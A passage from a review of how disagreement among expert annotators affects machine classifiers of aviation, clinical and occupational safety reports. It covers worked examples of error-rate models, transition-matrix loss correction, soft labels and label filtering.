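| Troubleshooting | 649 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Confusion | 1,143 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Physiological – Other | 131 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
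| Human-Machine Interface | 714 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Workload | 774 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Distraction | 903 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Time Pressure | 560 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Training / Qualification | 554 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Other / Unknown | 188 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa between the classifier and the ASRS analysts, estimated from the published figures by treating the classifier as a second annotator. The estimate assumes that the test set was a fifth of the data, about 3,450 reports, which fits the 5% frequency that the researchers give for Fatigue.

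The results look considerably different when measured by kappa, because F1 is inflated for common labels. Situational Awareness has the third-highest F1, but the analysts gave that label to about 58% of the test reports. Flagging reports at random would therefore have given a precision of about 0.58, and the classifier's was 0.62. Giving the label to every report would have produced an F1 of 0.74. So the classifier had learned very little about what the analysts meant by situational awareness, though it had clearly learned something about fatigue.

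This also complicates any comparison with the human annotators. Alpha corrects for chance but F1 does not, so the two measures could rank the labels differently even if the same labels were difficult for both people and the classifier.

### Keywords or inconsistent labels

Boesser and Jentsch found that the word "fatigue" was by far the classifier's strongest predictor of the Fatigue label. People probably rely on the same word, along with others such as "tired" and "sleep". Distraction is harder to identify because a distracted pilot may describe only a radio call and a missed altitude, leaving the reader to connect them. If this explanation is right, annotators' disagreement and the classifier's errors both come from reports that do not name the human factor, and the disagreement does not cause the errors.

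The researchers ask why anyone would use machine learning if a few hand-written rules work as well. Agreement on Fatigue may also show only that annotators apply the label whenever a reporter mentions tiredness. They would then agree with each other and with a keyword search without having determined whether tiredness contributed to the event.

The other explanation is that inconsistent training labels limit the classifier's performance. For example, some ASRS analysts might record Situational Awareness for almost any human error, while others reserve it for a crew that has lost track of its position. The label would then depend partly on which analyst handled the report. The narrative doesn't show who that was, so the classifier could learn only how analysts label such reports on average.

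The classifier did much worse on Situational Awareness, with about 8,000 training examples, than on Fatigue, with about 700, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference. Random slips in the training labels should have largely averaged out over 8,000 examples. The result is therefore some indirect evidence of lasting differences between analysts, which would remain in the test labels however many training reports the developer added. But it is equally compatible with a simple classifier that cannot recognise a lapse of awareness unless the reporter names it.

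In *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management*, Jonk, de Vries and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a stronger classifier, the pre-trained language model BERT, on a larger set of 50,755 ASRS reports with the same 12 human factors. The model's most confident label was correct on 67% of test reports. In Boesser and Jentsch's sample, a program that always answered "Situational Awareness" would have been correct on about 58%. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that a better model and more reports solved the problem.

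Jonk and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on Canadian reports, which analysts had labeled with 27 event categories, such as bird strike and runway incursion. It got every label right on 70% of those reports, compared with 20% for the ASRS human factors. The researchers call low agreement among the ASRS analysts a likely cause of the poor result, but they did not measure that agreement.

They list other possible causes, which are hard to dismiss. ASRS reports come from the people involved, whereas 80% of the Canadian ones come from the country's air traffic control provider. The human-factors categories may be less distinct. The ASRS reports also have more labels each (roughly 2.3 versus 1.2, judging from the published precision and recall), and one wrong label prevents an exact match. A classifier that made each of 12 yes-or-no decisions correctly 87.5% of the time would get all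 12 right on only a fifth of reports if its errors were independent. The difference between 70% and 20% fits the earlier finding that experts agree more about events than about causes, but it is weak evidence that disagreement among experts caused the difference.

### A dataset with one main annotator

Abedin and colleagues created their own labels for ASRS reports, using the 14 causes from NASA researchers. Their annotators were an undergraduate and a graduate student, so the labels are not strictly expert codes. Both students labelled 233 reports, discussed their differences and agreed on how to interpret the definitions, which they had found vague. One then labelled the remaining 1,100 reports alone, and the other labelled 100 of these as a check.

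The researchers report an alpha of 0.72 with the MASI distance before the discussion of the definitions and 0.66 on the check. If both figures are right, the discussion did not raise agreement, and the second figure is just below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

An alpha of 0.72 does not fit the paper's own counts. The students agreed completely on 80 reports, partially on 53 and not at all on 100. Under MASI, a complete disagreement has a distance of 1 and a partial one has a distance of more than 1/3. The average observed distance is therefore at least (100 + 53 ÷ 3) ÷ 233, or about 0.5. Since the distance expected by chance cannot exceed 1, alpha cannot exceed about 0.5. The published figure could be right only if "completely disagreed" included reports to which the students gave some of the same codes. Anyone who uses this dataset should recalculate the agreement from the original labels,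 if they still exist.

The simplest classifier assigned a cause whenever a report contained a word or phrase from a list for that cause. One of the researchers chose 177 such expressions by hand, and a program added similar ones from 140,599 unlabelled reports. This method reached an F1 of 50.2%. A support vector machine, a standard trained classifier of the time, reached 53.7% when cross-validation let it train on more labelled reports. The small difference between the two scores supports the keyword explanation, although both methods made many errors.

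One student's labelling habits shaped both the training and the test labels, which should have helped a classifier that could learn those habits. But the original training set had only 233 reports, with one example of Illusion, three of Unexpected and five of Pressure. No classifier could have learned much about those causes from so few examples, even with perfect labels. The student never labelled any report twice, so it is unclear how consistent the habits were.

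### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested how much labels matter by changing the annotator and keeping everything else the same. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each used the same 60 sets of readings to rate how ill the patient was, on a five-point scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each set contained two drug doses and four clinical measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, but no safety reports or other text. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings.

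They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 sets of readings from another intensive-care database. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A hospital that installed one of these models would therefore get quite different ratings depending on which expert's judgement the developer had used.

The models clearly reflected some of their consultants' rating habits. One consultant rated 10.0% of the training cases E and 3.3% C, and the model trained on those ratings gave 11.2% E and 1.4% C. Another consultant rated only 1.7% E but 36.7% C, and that consultant's model gave 1.5% E and 12.5% C. Kappa between the two models was 0.27. Both models reproduced their own consultant's ratings comparatively well in internal tests, so neither consultant seems to have been careless.

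However, some of the disagreement between the models may not come from the consultants. With only 60 training cases, two models trained on different cases rated by the same consultant might also disagree. The study doesn't include this comparison, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the small sample. Sylolypavan and colleagues mention the small and unbalanced training set, the choice of measurements and differences between hospitals as possible reasons for the models' poor performance.

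They also tested whether a majority vote gives better labels. A model trained on the majority rating of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the outside data. When they included only consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well (an internal F1 above 0.7), the score rose to 0.438. They recommend checking how "learnable" each expert's labels are before forming a consensus.

The evidence doesn't fully support this recommendation. All the outside patients either left intensive care alive or died within the next hour, and the researchers counted a model as correct only if it answered A for survivors and E for those who died, so a model that chose a middle rating was always wrong. Majority votes may well favour the middle ratings, so the test may have penalised caution more than bad judgement. Tossing a coin between A and E would have scored 0.5, better than either consensus model. A consultant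 whose ratings are easy to learn may also be following a simple rule that leaves out something important.

### The same case in a different record

A classifier can use only what somebody wrote about a case. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving classifiers different accounts of the same cases with the same labels. Its clearest results come from 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display made by GE Aerospace, which funded the study. Each repair produced a customer complaint, a technician's report after diagnosis and a repair note. The label was the part that the workshop had replaced, taken from the parts records, so nobody had to interpret a text to assign it.

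| Text given to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Customer's complaint | 0.327 |
| Technician's report | 0.783 |
| Repair note | 0.910 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 averaged over the four labels, with equal weight for each. Changing the input text affected it by up to 0.583, whereas changing the modelling method affected it by at most 0.092. The same type of model could predict the labels from the technician's reports, but a developer who had seen only the score of 0.327 might have blamed the labels or the model. The customers' complaints averaged 50 characters and were written before anyone had diagnosed the fault. The repair note's score is less impressive than it looks, because the note can name the replaced part.

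Ihshaish and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 89,194 ASRS reports, divided equally between those whose primary problem was the aircraft and those with another primary problem. The classifiers read either the reporter's narrative or the short synopsis that an ASRS analyst writes. Neural models scored about 0.875 on the narrative and 0.890 on the synopsis, although the typical synopsis is only about a tenth as long. A classifier based on word counts scored about the same on both. It scored higher than one of the neural models on narratives but lower on synopses, so the ranking of the methods depended on which text they read.

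Scores on the synopsis may be inflated, because the analyst who writes it also assigns the primary problem and probably mentions whatever seemed important to that decision. The classifier's input then includes some of the annotator's opinion. The score on the narrative is the relevant one for a developer who wants to code new reports before an analyst has seen them.

Some events also have an account from a second reporter. Models trained on the main narratives scored 0.165 to 0.187 lower on the second accounts of the same events. The gap fell to about zero when the second account was nearly as long as the main narrative. The second accounts seem to have been harder to classify mainly because they were less complete.

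Even the label from the parts records could be disputed. GE maintenance engineers reviewed 168 cases in which a model's prediction from the technician's report did not match the part in the record. They attributed 126 to a conflict between the report and the parts record, and only 35 to the model. Such conflicts are plausible because workshops sometimes replace a part that works. But the engineers could see both the label and the prediction, which may have influenced them, and they reviewed no cases in which the two matched. The researchers therefore treat the review as exploratory.

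### Accident roles in other industries

Newer classifiers can do well on accident narratives when the coding task stays close to the text. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026) divided French accident reports into short passages and had two experts label each passage as the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident event or its consequence. The experts could label something an unfavourable condition only if the report explicitly presented it as one. For example, a machine counted as part of the work situation unless the report described it as defective or lacking a guard.

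The experts agreed well under these rules, though, as in Ergai's experiment, they did not have to find the relevant passages themselves. The researchers trained classifiers on 42,244 passages from construction accidents and tested them on other industries without further training. The table compares a classifier based on word counts with a fine-tuned language model. Balanced accuracy is the share of each role's passages classified correctly, averaged over the four roles.

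| Source of the reports | Experts' kappa | Balanced accuracy, word counts | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (cross-validation) | 0.88 | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Metallurgy | 0.84 | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Chemistry and plastics | 0.83 | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| A cleaning company | 0.91 | 70.1% | 81.3% |

In the first three rows, which come from one national database, the classifiers did better where the experts agreed more. The cleaning company's reports had the highest human agreement but the lowest classifier scores. They came from a different reporting system and were much shorter, with about two passages each instead of seven. Unfavourable conditions were rare in them, and balanced accuracy gives mistakes on a rare role as much total weight as mistakes on a common one. Expert agreement on a new set of reports therefore does not guarantee that an existing classifier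 will work on them.

The fine-tuned model also beat the word-count classifier by about 11 percentage points on average across the three new sources. Both used the same labels and passages, so at least that much of the word-count classifier's error came from its method. A simple method may also explain some of the low scores from 2021, since Boesser and Jentsch used a basic algorithm and noticed that it struggled with labels that required context. Their scores are now better evidence about differences between labels than about what current software can do.

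Experts and models had trouble with some of the same distinctions. In the cleaning company's reports, 411 of the experts' 609 disagreements were about whether a passage described an event or a consequence. Many of these passages described an impact on part of the body without mentioning an injury. The written rule classifies such an impact as an event, but one expert had evidently treated it as harm. Yapi and colleagues suggest that these boundaries are intrinsically difficult. That may be true of very short passages, but this boundary has a clear rule, and further training might remove much of the disagreement.

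Other categories give a classifier much less to learn from. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a test of a small language model, three reviewers first marked concepts in aviation narratives. Their kappa on whether a narrative contained a technical factor was 0.858, compared with 0.772 for a human factor, 0.494 for a hazard, and 0.059 for a contributing factor. At least one reviewer marked a contributing factor in 12 of the 232 narratives, but all three did so in none of them. A gold label for that category would depend almost entirely on how the reviewers settled their differences.

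### Poor labels, poor text and poor models

Suppose an ASRS analyst labels a report Distraction and a classifier does not. The analyst may have made a mistake or used a broad definition. The narrative may omit the distraction. Or the classifier may have misclassified a narrative that any pilot would find clear. Each of these counts as the same error in the developer's results, and an F1 score does not distinguish between them.

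In ASRS data, a correct label can easily look wrong when the published narrative omits the facts behind it. An analyst may have learned of a distraction by phoning the reporter, or from material left out of the public record, and labeled the report correctly, but neither a classifier nor a second annotator can recover that label from the published narrative. Boesser and Jentsch regard the content of the narratives as a major source of disagreement among annotators, and suggest improving reporting forms with prompts based on interview techniques. Better forms would help with missing facts, but probably less with causes that experts would dispute even after an interview.

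None of these studies varies the labels, the text and the model separately on one set of safety reports. The intensive-care study varies the labels but has no text. The GE study varies the text, but its labels do not come from expert readers. The French study varies the model and the industry, but trains only on the codes the two experts finally agreed on.

Boesser and Jentsch's 400 reports would be a good place to start, because six people and the ASRS analysts have already labelled them. A researcher could score each of the six against the ASRS labels as if that person were a classifier, then score a current model on the same reports. If the people did much better than the model, the model would be the problem. If the people and the model all did badly, the researcher could compare the six people's labels with each other. Close agreement among them would suggest that the ASRS analysts had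 extra information or unusual habits, and wide disagreement would suggest a problem with the narratives or the definitions. The researcher could then call reporters to find out which of those two was the problem, but only for new reports, because the old ones are anonymous.

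## Training methods for noisy and disputed labels

Few organisations can afford to recode thousands of old reports, so researchers have looked for better ways to train classifiers on the existing codes. Some methods estimate how often annotators make mistakes and correct for them, some keep the disagreement in the training data, and some remove labels that look wrong. Each method relies on an assumption about what disagreement means. The published tests mostly use photographs or short sentences rather than safety reports.

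### Estimating annotators' error rates

A majority vote counts every annotator's label equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that gives more weight to annotators who seem to be right more often, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Their motivating example was patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record it differently.

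For a yes-or-no code such as fatigue, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give each report a provisional probability that the code applies, usually the share of annotators who chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common the code is and how often each annotator is right.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability for each report.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

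Suppose that after a few rounds the model estimates that fatigue applies to 20% of reports. Three analysts, with the estimated error rates below, vote yes, no and yes on one report.

| Analyst | Sensitivity | Specificity | Vote | Chance of this vote if the code applies | Chance of this vote if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.95 | No | 0.30 | 0.95 |
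| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In step 3, the model multiplies the chances of the three votes together with the frequency of each answer:

Code applies: 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.0324

Code does not apply: 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.0304

The probability that the code applies is 0.0324 ÷ (0.0324 + 0.0304), or about 0.52. A majority vote would record fatigue, but under the model the two labels are almost equally likely. The third analyst's yes is weak evidence because that analyst also says yes to 40% of the reports without fatigue. If the code applied to only 10% of reports, the probability would be 0.32, and the more likely label would be the opposite of the majority's. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives a similar example in which a category with two of three votes has a probability of 0.11.

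When the model returns to step 2, this report counts as 0.52 of a fatigue case and 0.48 of a case without fatigue. The first analyst's yes slightly raises their estimated sensitivity and slightly lowers their estimated specificity.

The text of a report can also help estimate its label. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier while estimating the annotators' error rates, and used its prediction for each item in place of the label's overall frequency. If the classifier gave the report in the earlier example a 50% chance of fatigue because the pilot described a sleepless night, the same three votes would produce a probability of 0.81.

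### When the model mistakes disagreement for error

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every report has one correct answer, that an annotator's error rates are the same for all reports with the same correct answer, and that annotators make mistakes independently. Raykar and colleagues, who worked with radiologists' readings of scans, admit in footnotes that the last two assumptions are not strictly true. Some radiologists are particularly good at spotting certain kinds of tumour, and nearly all recognise an advanced cancer.

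In simulations reported in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the model recovered the correct label for 88.7% of items with three annotators each, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. The gap was wider when the annotators' error rates differed between the two classes (88.1% against 79.4%). But simulated annotators make only the kinds of mistake that a researcher has programmed, and every simulated item has a correct label.

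*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports a different result with real annotators. Kohli applied the model to two sets of chatbot conversations, in which at least 58 people had rated each conversation as safe or unsafe. The model gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other, although the raters often disagreed. It accounted for the disagreement by estimating that raters recognised a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli argues that the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but adds that the test does not show that the raters' original proportions are more correct.

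This false certainty grows with the number of annotators. Suppose analysts split 70 to 30 on whether fatigue contributed to the runway landing, and the model sets each analyst's sensitivity and specificity at 0.7. With even prior odds, a vote of seven to three gives a 97% probability that fatigue contributed, and a vote of fourteen to six gives 99.9%. These probabilities are reasonable if the question has a correct answer that each analyst gets right 70% of the time. If the analysts instead disagree about how large a part fatigue must play before they code it, the high probability reflects only confidence about which opinion is more common.

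*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension that also estimates how difficult each item is. This is more realistic, because an experienced pilot can be reliable on clear reports and unreliable on vague ones. But GLAD still assumes that a difficult report has one correct label.

### Too few annotators

Safety projects also tend to have too few annotators for the model. When two people answer a yes-or-no question, there are four pairs of answers. The shares of these pairs add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: how common the code is, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each person. Many combinations of error rates therefore fit the data equally well. With three people there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, so three is the minimum unless the developer has other information.

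*REALM* (2026) points out that methods that combine several labels do not apply to reports that only one person coded. These include most of the reports in the hospital studies by de Feijter, Bowditch and their colleagues.

Some reports with trusted labels can supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model with only two annotators, both language models, and took the starting values for their error rates from 400 items that people had labelled. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, held the labels of a trusted subset fixed. It also gave its in-house experts a starting record equivalent to 50 correct answers, so that the model would begin with a high estimate of their accuracy. An airline could do the same for its senior analysts, but the results would then partly reflect the airline's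 own opinion of them.

Rare codes need much larger samples. If a code truly applies to 1% of 1,000 reports, the model has to estimate an analyst's sensitivity from about ten cases. An analyst who finds 80% of such cases on average could easily find anywhere from five to all ten of these, so the estimate would be very rough even if the true labels were known.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

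A developer who has only one code per report can still estimate how often the staff as a whole confuse one category with another. These rates form a transition matrix. For each correct category, a row gives the probability that analysts record it as each possible category. The invented matrix below covers three of the 19 HFACS categories.

| Correct category | Recorded as skill-based error | Recorded as decision error | Recorded as inadequate supervision |
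|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Decision error | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Training normally adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its predicted probabilities match the recorded code. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that code. Suppose that, for one narrative, a classifier gives decision error a probability of 0.95, skill-based error 0.04 and inadequate supervision 0.01. If the analyst recorded a skill-based error, the loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, and training will push the classifier strongly towards the analyst's code.

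Loss correction puts the matrix between the prediction and the comparison. The classifier still predicts the correct category, but the matrix converts this into a prediction of what an analyst would record:

P(recorded as skill-based) = 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.30

The loss is now −ln 0.30, or 1.2. The analyst's code is no longer very surprising, because analysts record 28% of decision errors this way. The classifier therefore changes its prediction much less. After training, the developer removes the matrix and uses the classifier's own probabilities.

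Correction works well when the matrix is right. Díaz and Steele (2021), in *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels*, trained on photographs of three kinds of clothing with half of the labels deliberately changed. With the known matrix, the classifier was right on about 87% of correctly labelled test images. On a set of colour photographs, where they had to estimate the matrix, it was right on only about 50%. Those photographs were also harder to classify, so the difference does not show how much a poor estimate of the matrix reduced accuracy.

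This method makes the same assumption about disagreement as the Dawid-Skene model. If analysts record 70% of a certain kind of report as decision errors, 28% as skill-based errors and 2% as inadequate supervision, the corrected classifier labels all of them decision errors, because those are the rates in the second row. The 30% of analysts who chose another code do not affect the result.

### Where the matrix comes from

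Recorded codes alone cannot determine the matrix. If analysts record 70% of similar reports as decision errors and 30% as skill-based errors, all of the reports may be decision errors and the analysts wrong 30% of the time, or 30% may really be skill-based errors and the analysts always right.

One solution is to find anchor points, examples that almost certainly belong to one category. If a report is certainly a decision error, any other code on it or on reports just like it must be a mistake, and the rates of these mistakes fill in the second row of the matrix. *Dual T* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the recorded codes. The developer then takes the report with the highest predicted probability of a decision error as the anchor and copies the classifier's probabilities for that report into the matrix. When there are more than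 two categories, no theorem guarantees that the chosen report is a real anchor.

This procedure also needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to learn from noisy codes. *Dual T* therefore calculates the transition matrix by multiplying two others. The first links the correct category to the category the classifier predicts, and the second links the predicted category to the recorded code. The developer can fill in the second matrix by counting.

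The alternative is to obtain some clean labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) trained one part of a network to predict the noisy labels, ran it on a small set with correct labels, and averaged its predictions for each correct category to get the rows of the matrix. In their comparison, GLC, an earlier method of this kind, reached 89.7% accuracy on a standard set of photographs when 20% of the training labels were noisy and 80.3% when 60% were. MW-Net, which has no matrix and gives suspicious examples less weight, did about as well, with 89.8% and 81.7%. The clean labels may therefore have helped more than the matrix did.

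Clean labels are practical to obtain for some safety codes. A developer could check the "Aircraft Damaged" label against maintenance records for a few hundred reports. But for a code that applies to 1% of reports, someone would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen reports to find 50 cases.

It is unclear what would count as a clean label for a causal code. A developer could ask a panel to adjudicate 500 reports, but the matrix would only show how often the original analysts' codes differ from the panel's. Anchor points have the same problem, because the reports that a classifier most confidently codes as fatigue will be those in which the pilot repeatedly mentions being tired, and such a report can give no indication of what effect the tiredness had.

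### Using the structure of the coding scheme

A full matrix for HFACS has 342 error rates to estimate, because analysts could record each of the 19 categories as any of the other 18. In *Masking*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) reduce this number by ruling out implausible confusions in advance. In a hierarchical scheme, they expect annotators to confuse neighbours, such as beavers and otters, but not members of different groups, such as otters and flowers. If analysts confused HFACS categories only within the same level, there would be 80 error rates to estimate.

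This would be too strict for HFACS, because about half of the disagreements over categories in Ergai's experiment crossed levels. That is less than the 77% or so expected if people had picked differing categories at random, so neighbouring categories are confused more often than others. But a developer who ruled out confusion across levels would exclude the runway report's main dispute, which is between skill-based error, an unsafe act, and fatigue, a precondition. It would be safer to treat such confusion as less likely than to rule it out.

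Han and colleagues suggest another pattern for ordered categories, in which annotators confuse only adjacent ones. This seems natural for a severity scale, but it would not fit the ratings from the South Korean nurses in Lee and colleagues' study, where the two most common ratings of the mislabelled specimen were two levels apart.

Many safety reports have several codes, and one code can help show whether another is correct. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) use a separate two-by-two matrix for each code, with one row for reports to which the code applies and one for the rest. Their example of related labels is a set of photographs in which fish always appear with water and birds with sky. If a photograph is labelled both "fish" and "sky", at least one label is probably wrong.

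This method uses other codes in place of other annotators. Li and colleagues prove that two noisy codes are not enough to determine the error rates of one of them, for the same reason that two annotators are not enough. Three are enough if the other two are independent of each other once the correct value of the first is known. Real labels usually depend on each other too much to meet this condition, so Li and colleagues also look for examples that are probably labelled correctly. Neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so the researchers select examples early in training, count how often labels occur together in them, and compare the counts with those in the full dataset.

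This method is attractive for safety reports because it needs only one annotator. But it assumes that errors on different codes are independent, and one analyst usually fills in the whole form, so an error on one code makes errors on the others more likely. For example, an analyst who decides that a crew was tired may tick Fatigue and leave out Distraction and Workload because tiredness seems to explain everything. The selection step may also fail for rare codes, because a network learns common patterns first and can mistake an unusual but correct label for noise.

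### Soft labels

Soft labels do not require a single correct answer. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category, so a report on which seven analysts chose skill-based error and three chose fatigue gets the label 0.7 and 0.3. The loss is a weighted average of the usual losses:

loss = −(0.7 × ln p₁ + 0.3 × ln p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two categories. The loss is lowest when they are also 0.7 and 0.3, so the classifier learns to predict how analysts would split between the categories. Training on soft labels assumes that the proportions are worth learning whether they come from different opinions or from mistakes, since a soft label gives an analyst's slip the same weight as a considered judgement.

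Kohli compared soft labels with majority labels and label smoothing on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Label smoothing makes every label equally uncertain without asking more annotators.

| Training labels | Accuracy against the majority | Distance from the annotators' proportions | Correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' |
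|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed, at the five strengths tested | 76.2–77.5% | 0.175–0.201 | 0.45–0.49 |
| Soft | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.64 |

The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the classifier became much better at recognising which pairs people would dispute. When Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested on labels from the other 20, the correlation was also higher for soft labels (0.58) than for majority labels (0.43). An organisation could use such a classifier to send disputed reports to a second analyst and code the rest automatically.

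Safety projects do not have 100 annotators per report, so Kohli's results for smaller groups are more relevant. The next table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels remained with fewer annotators.

| Annotators per item | Improvement in matching the proportions | Improvement in recognising disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |

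Three annotators are surprisingly useful, though the table slightly overstates how useful, because Kohli still used all 100 annotators' answers on separate items to decide when to stop training. Three annotators often fail to reveal a dispute on an individual report. If analysts would split 70 to 30 on a report, three of them will all agree 37% of the time, and the soft label will look as certain as one for a clear case. The classifier can partly make up for this by learning from many similar reports.

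For the same reason, a developer may be able to learn from disagreement even if each report has only one code. If an organisation assigns reports to its analysts at random, about 70% of reports like the runway landing will have one code and 30% the other, and an ordinary classifier will learn roughly those proportions. This does not work if one person coded nearly everything, or if a project published only its adjudicated codes.

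### One output for each annotator

Soft labels do not show who disagreed, so some developers train a network with a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share the layers that process the text, and each learns only from the reports that its annotator coded. The developer can average the outputs or report them separately, for example by predicting that two of five analysts would record fatigue.

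*REALM* cites evidence from 2022 that such models do better than training on a majority vote. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, testing 14 training methods on six datasets whose annotators had disagreed. Training on individual annotators' labels without merging them, or on soft labels, gave the best results across six measures. It is less clear that a separate output for each annotator improves much on soft labels, since both approaches avoid the majority vote.

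A model can learn an annotator's habits only if they are stable and visible in the text. In Sylolypavan and colleagues' study, models trained on intensive-care consultants' ratings did learn some of the consultants' habits. In Olsen and Shorrock's small retest, however, controllers repeated their own HFACS categories hardly more often than they agreed with each other, so a model would have few personal habits to learn.

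The developer must also know who coded each report, which the published ASRS narratives do not show. Rare codes are again a problem, because an analyst who has coded 500 reports will have used a code that applies to 1% of them about five times. If an organisation gives most of its air traffic control reports to analysts who are former controllers, their outputs may reflect the kinds of report they receive rather than how they apply the codes.

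*REALM* instead uses annotators' identities to try to recover the correct labels. During training, it learns how reliable each annotator is, even if only one person labelled each item. With one label per item, it can check an annotator's labels only against the classifier's predictions, so an analyst who notices causes that most colleagues overlook could look unreliable.

### Removing suspected errors

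Filtering is the simplest method to add to an existing project. The developer trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the codes on the rest, and looks for reports whose recorded code received a very low probability. The developer can then remove them, give them less weight or show them to an expert. The assumption is that an unlikely label is probably wrong.

Researchers often test filters by adding errors to a dataset, so that they know which labels a good filter should remove. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2025) did this with numerical labels, such as people's ages and clothing prices, in *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression*. Their filter did better than 14 other methods on six datasets. Random errors are relatively easy to find because the rest of the data contradicts them. Filtering should also work well for an analyst's slip on a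 clear report, which is a similar error.

A classifier can give a correct code on an unusual report as low a probability as a wrong code. Suppose a dataset has 59 fatigue codes, of which 40 are correct and 19 are wrong, as in the earlier example of a rare category. A classifier that relies on words such as "tired" might support 24 of the correct codes and 4 of the wrong ones. Removing the other 31 codes raises the share that are correct from 68% to 86%, but it also removes 16 real cases, probably those in which the pilot described the effects of fatigue without naming it. A classifier trained on the remaining reports would rely even more on the keywords.

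If the developer filters the test reports too, the score rises automatically, because the filter removes the reports on which the classifier and the analysts disagreed. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) cites evidence that training only on items with high agreement can make a classifier worse. Filtering out whole annotators carries a similar risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that removing suspected "spam" annotators distorts the proportions of labels in the data.

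Asking annotators for their reasons is a better way to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which used the first round of this data for a competition, the process produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements.

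With the runway report, an analyst who had ticked Distraction by mistake would probably withdraw it in the second round. A and C would each stand by their codes but might also accept each other's reasons. The method needs more than 15 judgements per item, which is too many for a whole database. A project could use it for the reports that a filter flags, with people deciding what to change.

### Errors that depend on the text

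In the usual transition matrix, the probability that analysts confuse two categories is the same for every report. In real reports, they are much more likely to confuse them if something in the text suggests the wrong category. Suppose a set of reports all describe skill-based errors, and analysts wrongly record an adverse mental state in 30% of those that mention tiredness and 5% of the others. If a fifth of the reports mention tiredness, the matrix entry is the average rate, 10%.

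For the reports that mention tiredness, the matrix accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points. If analysts recognise 90% of real adverse mental states, the corrected classifier will conclude that a quarter of these reports involve one, although none do:

(0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25

A matrix that varies with the text would solve this, but Li and colleagues explain that identifying one from noisy labels requires further assumptions. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) introduces a measure of how much error rates vary between items of the same class. The measure is zero when an ordinary matrix is adequate. An average matrix can still help when it is not exact. Kye and colleagues' method assumes fixed error rates, yet it achieved the best published result at the time on a large collection of clothing photographs whose label errors depend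 on the image.

### Annotators with the same training

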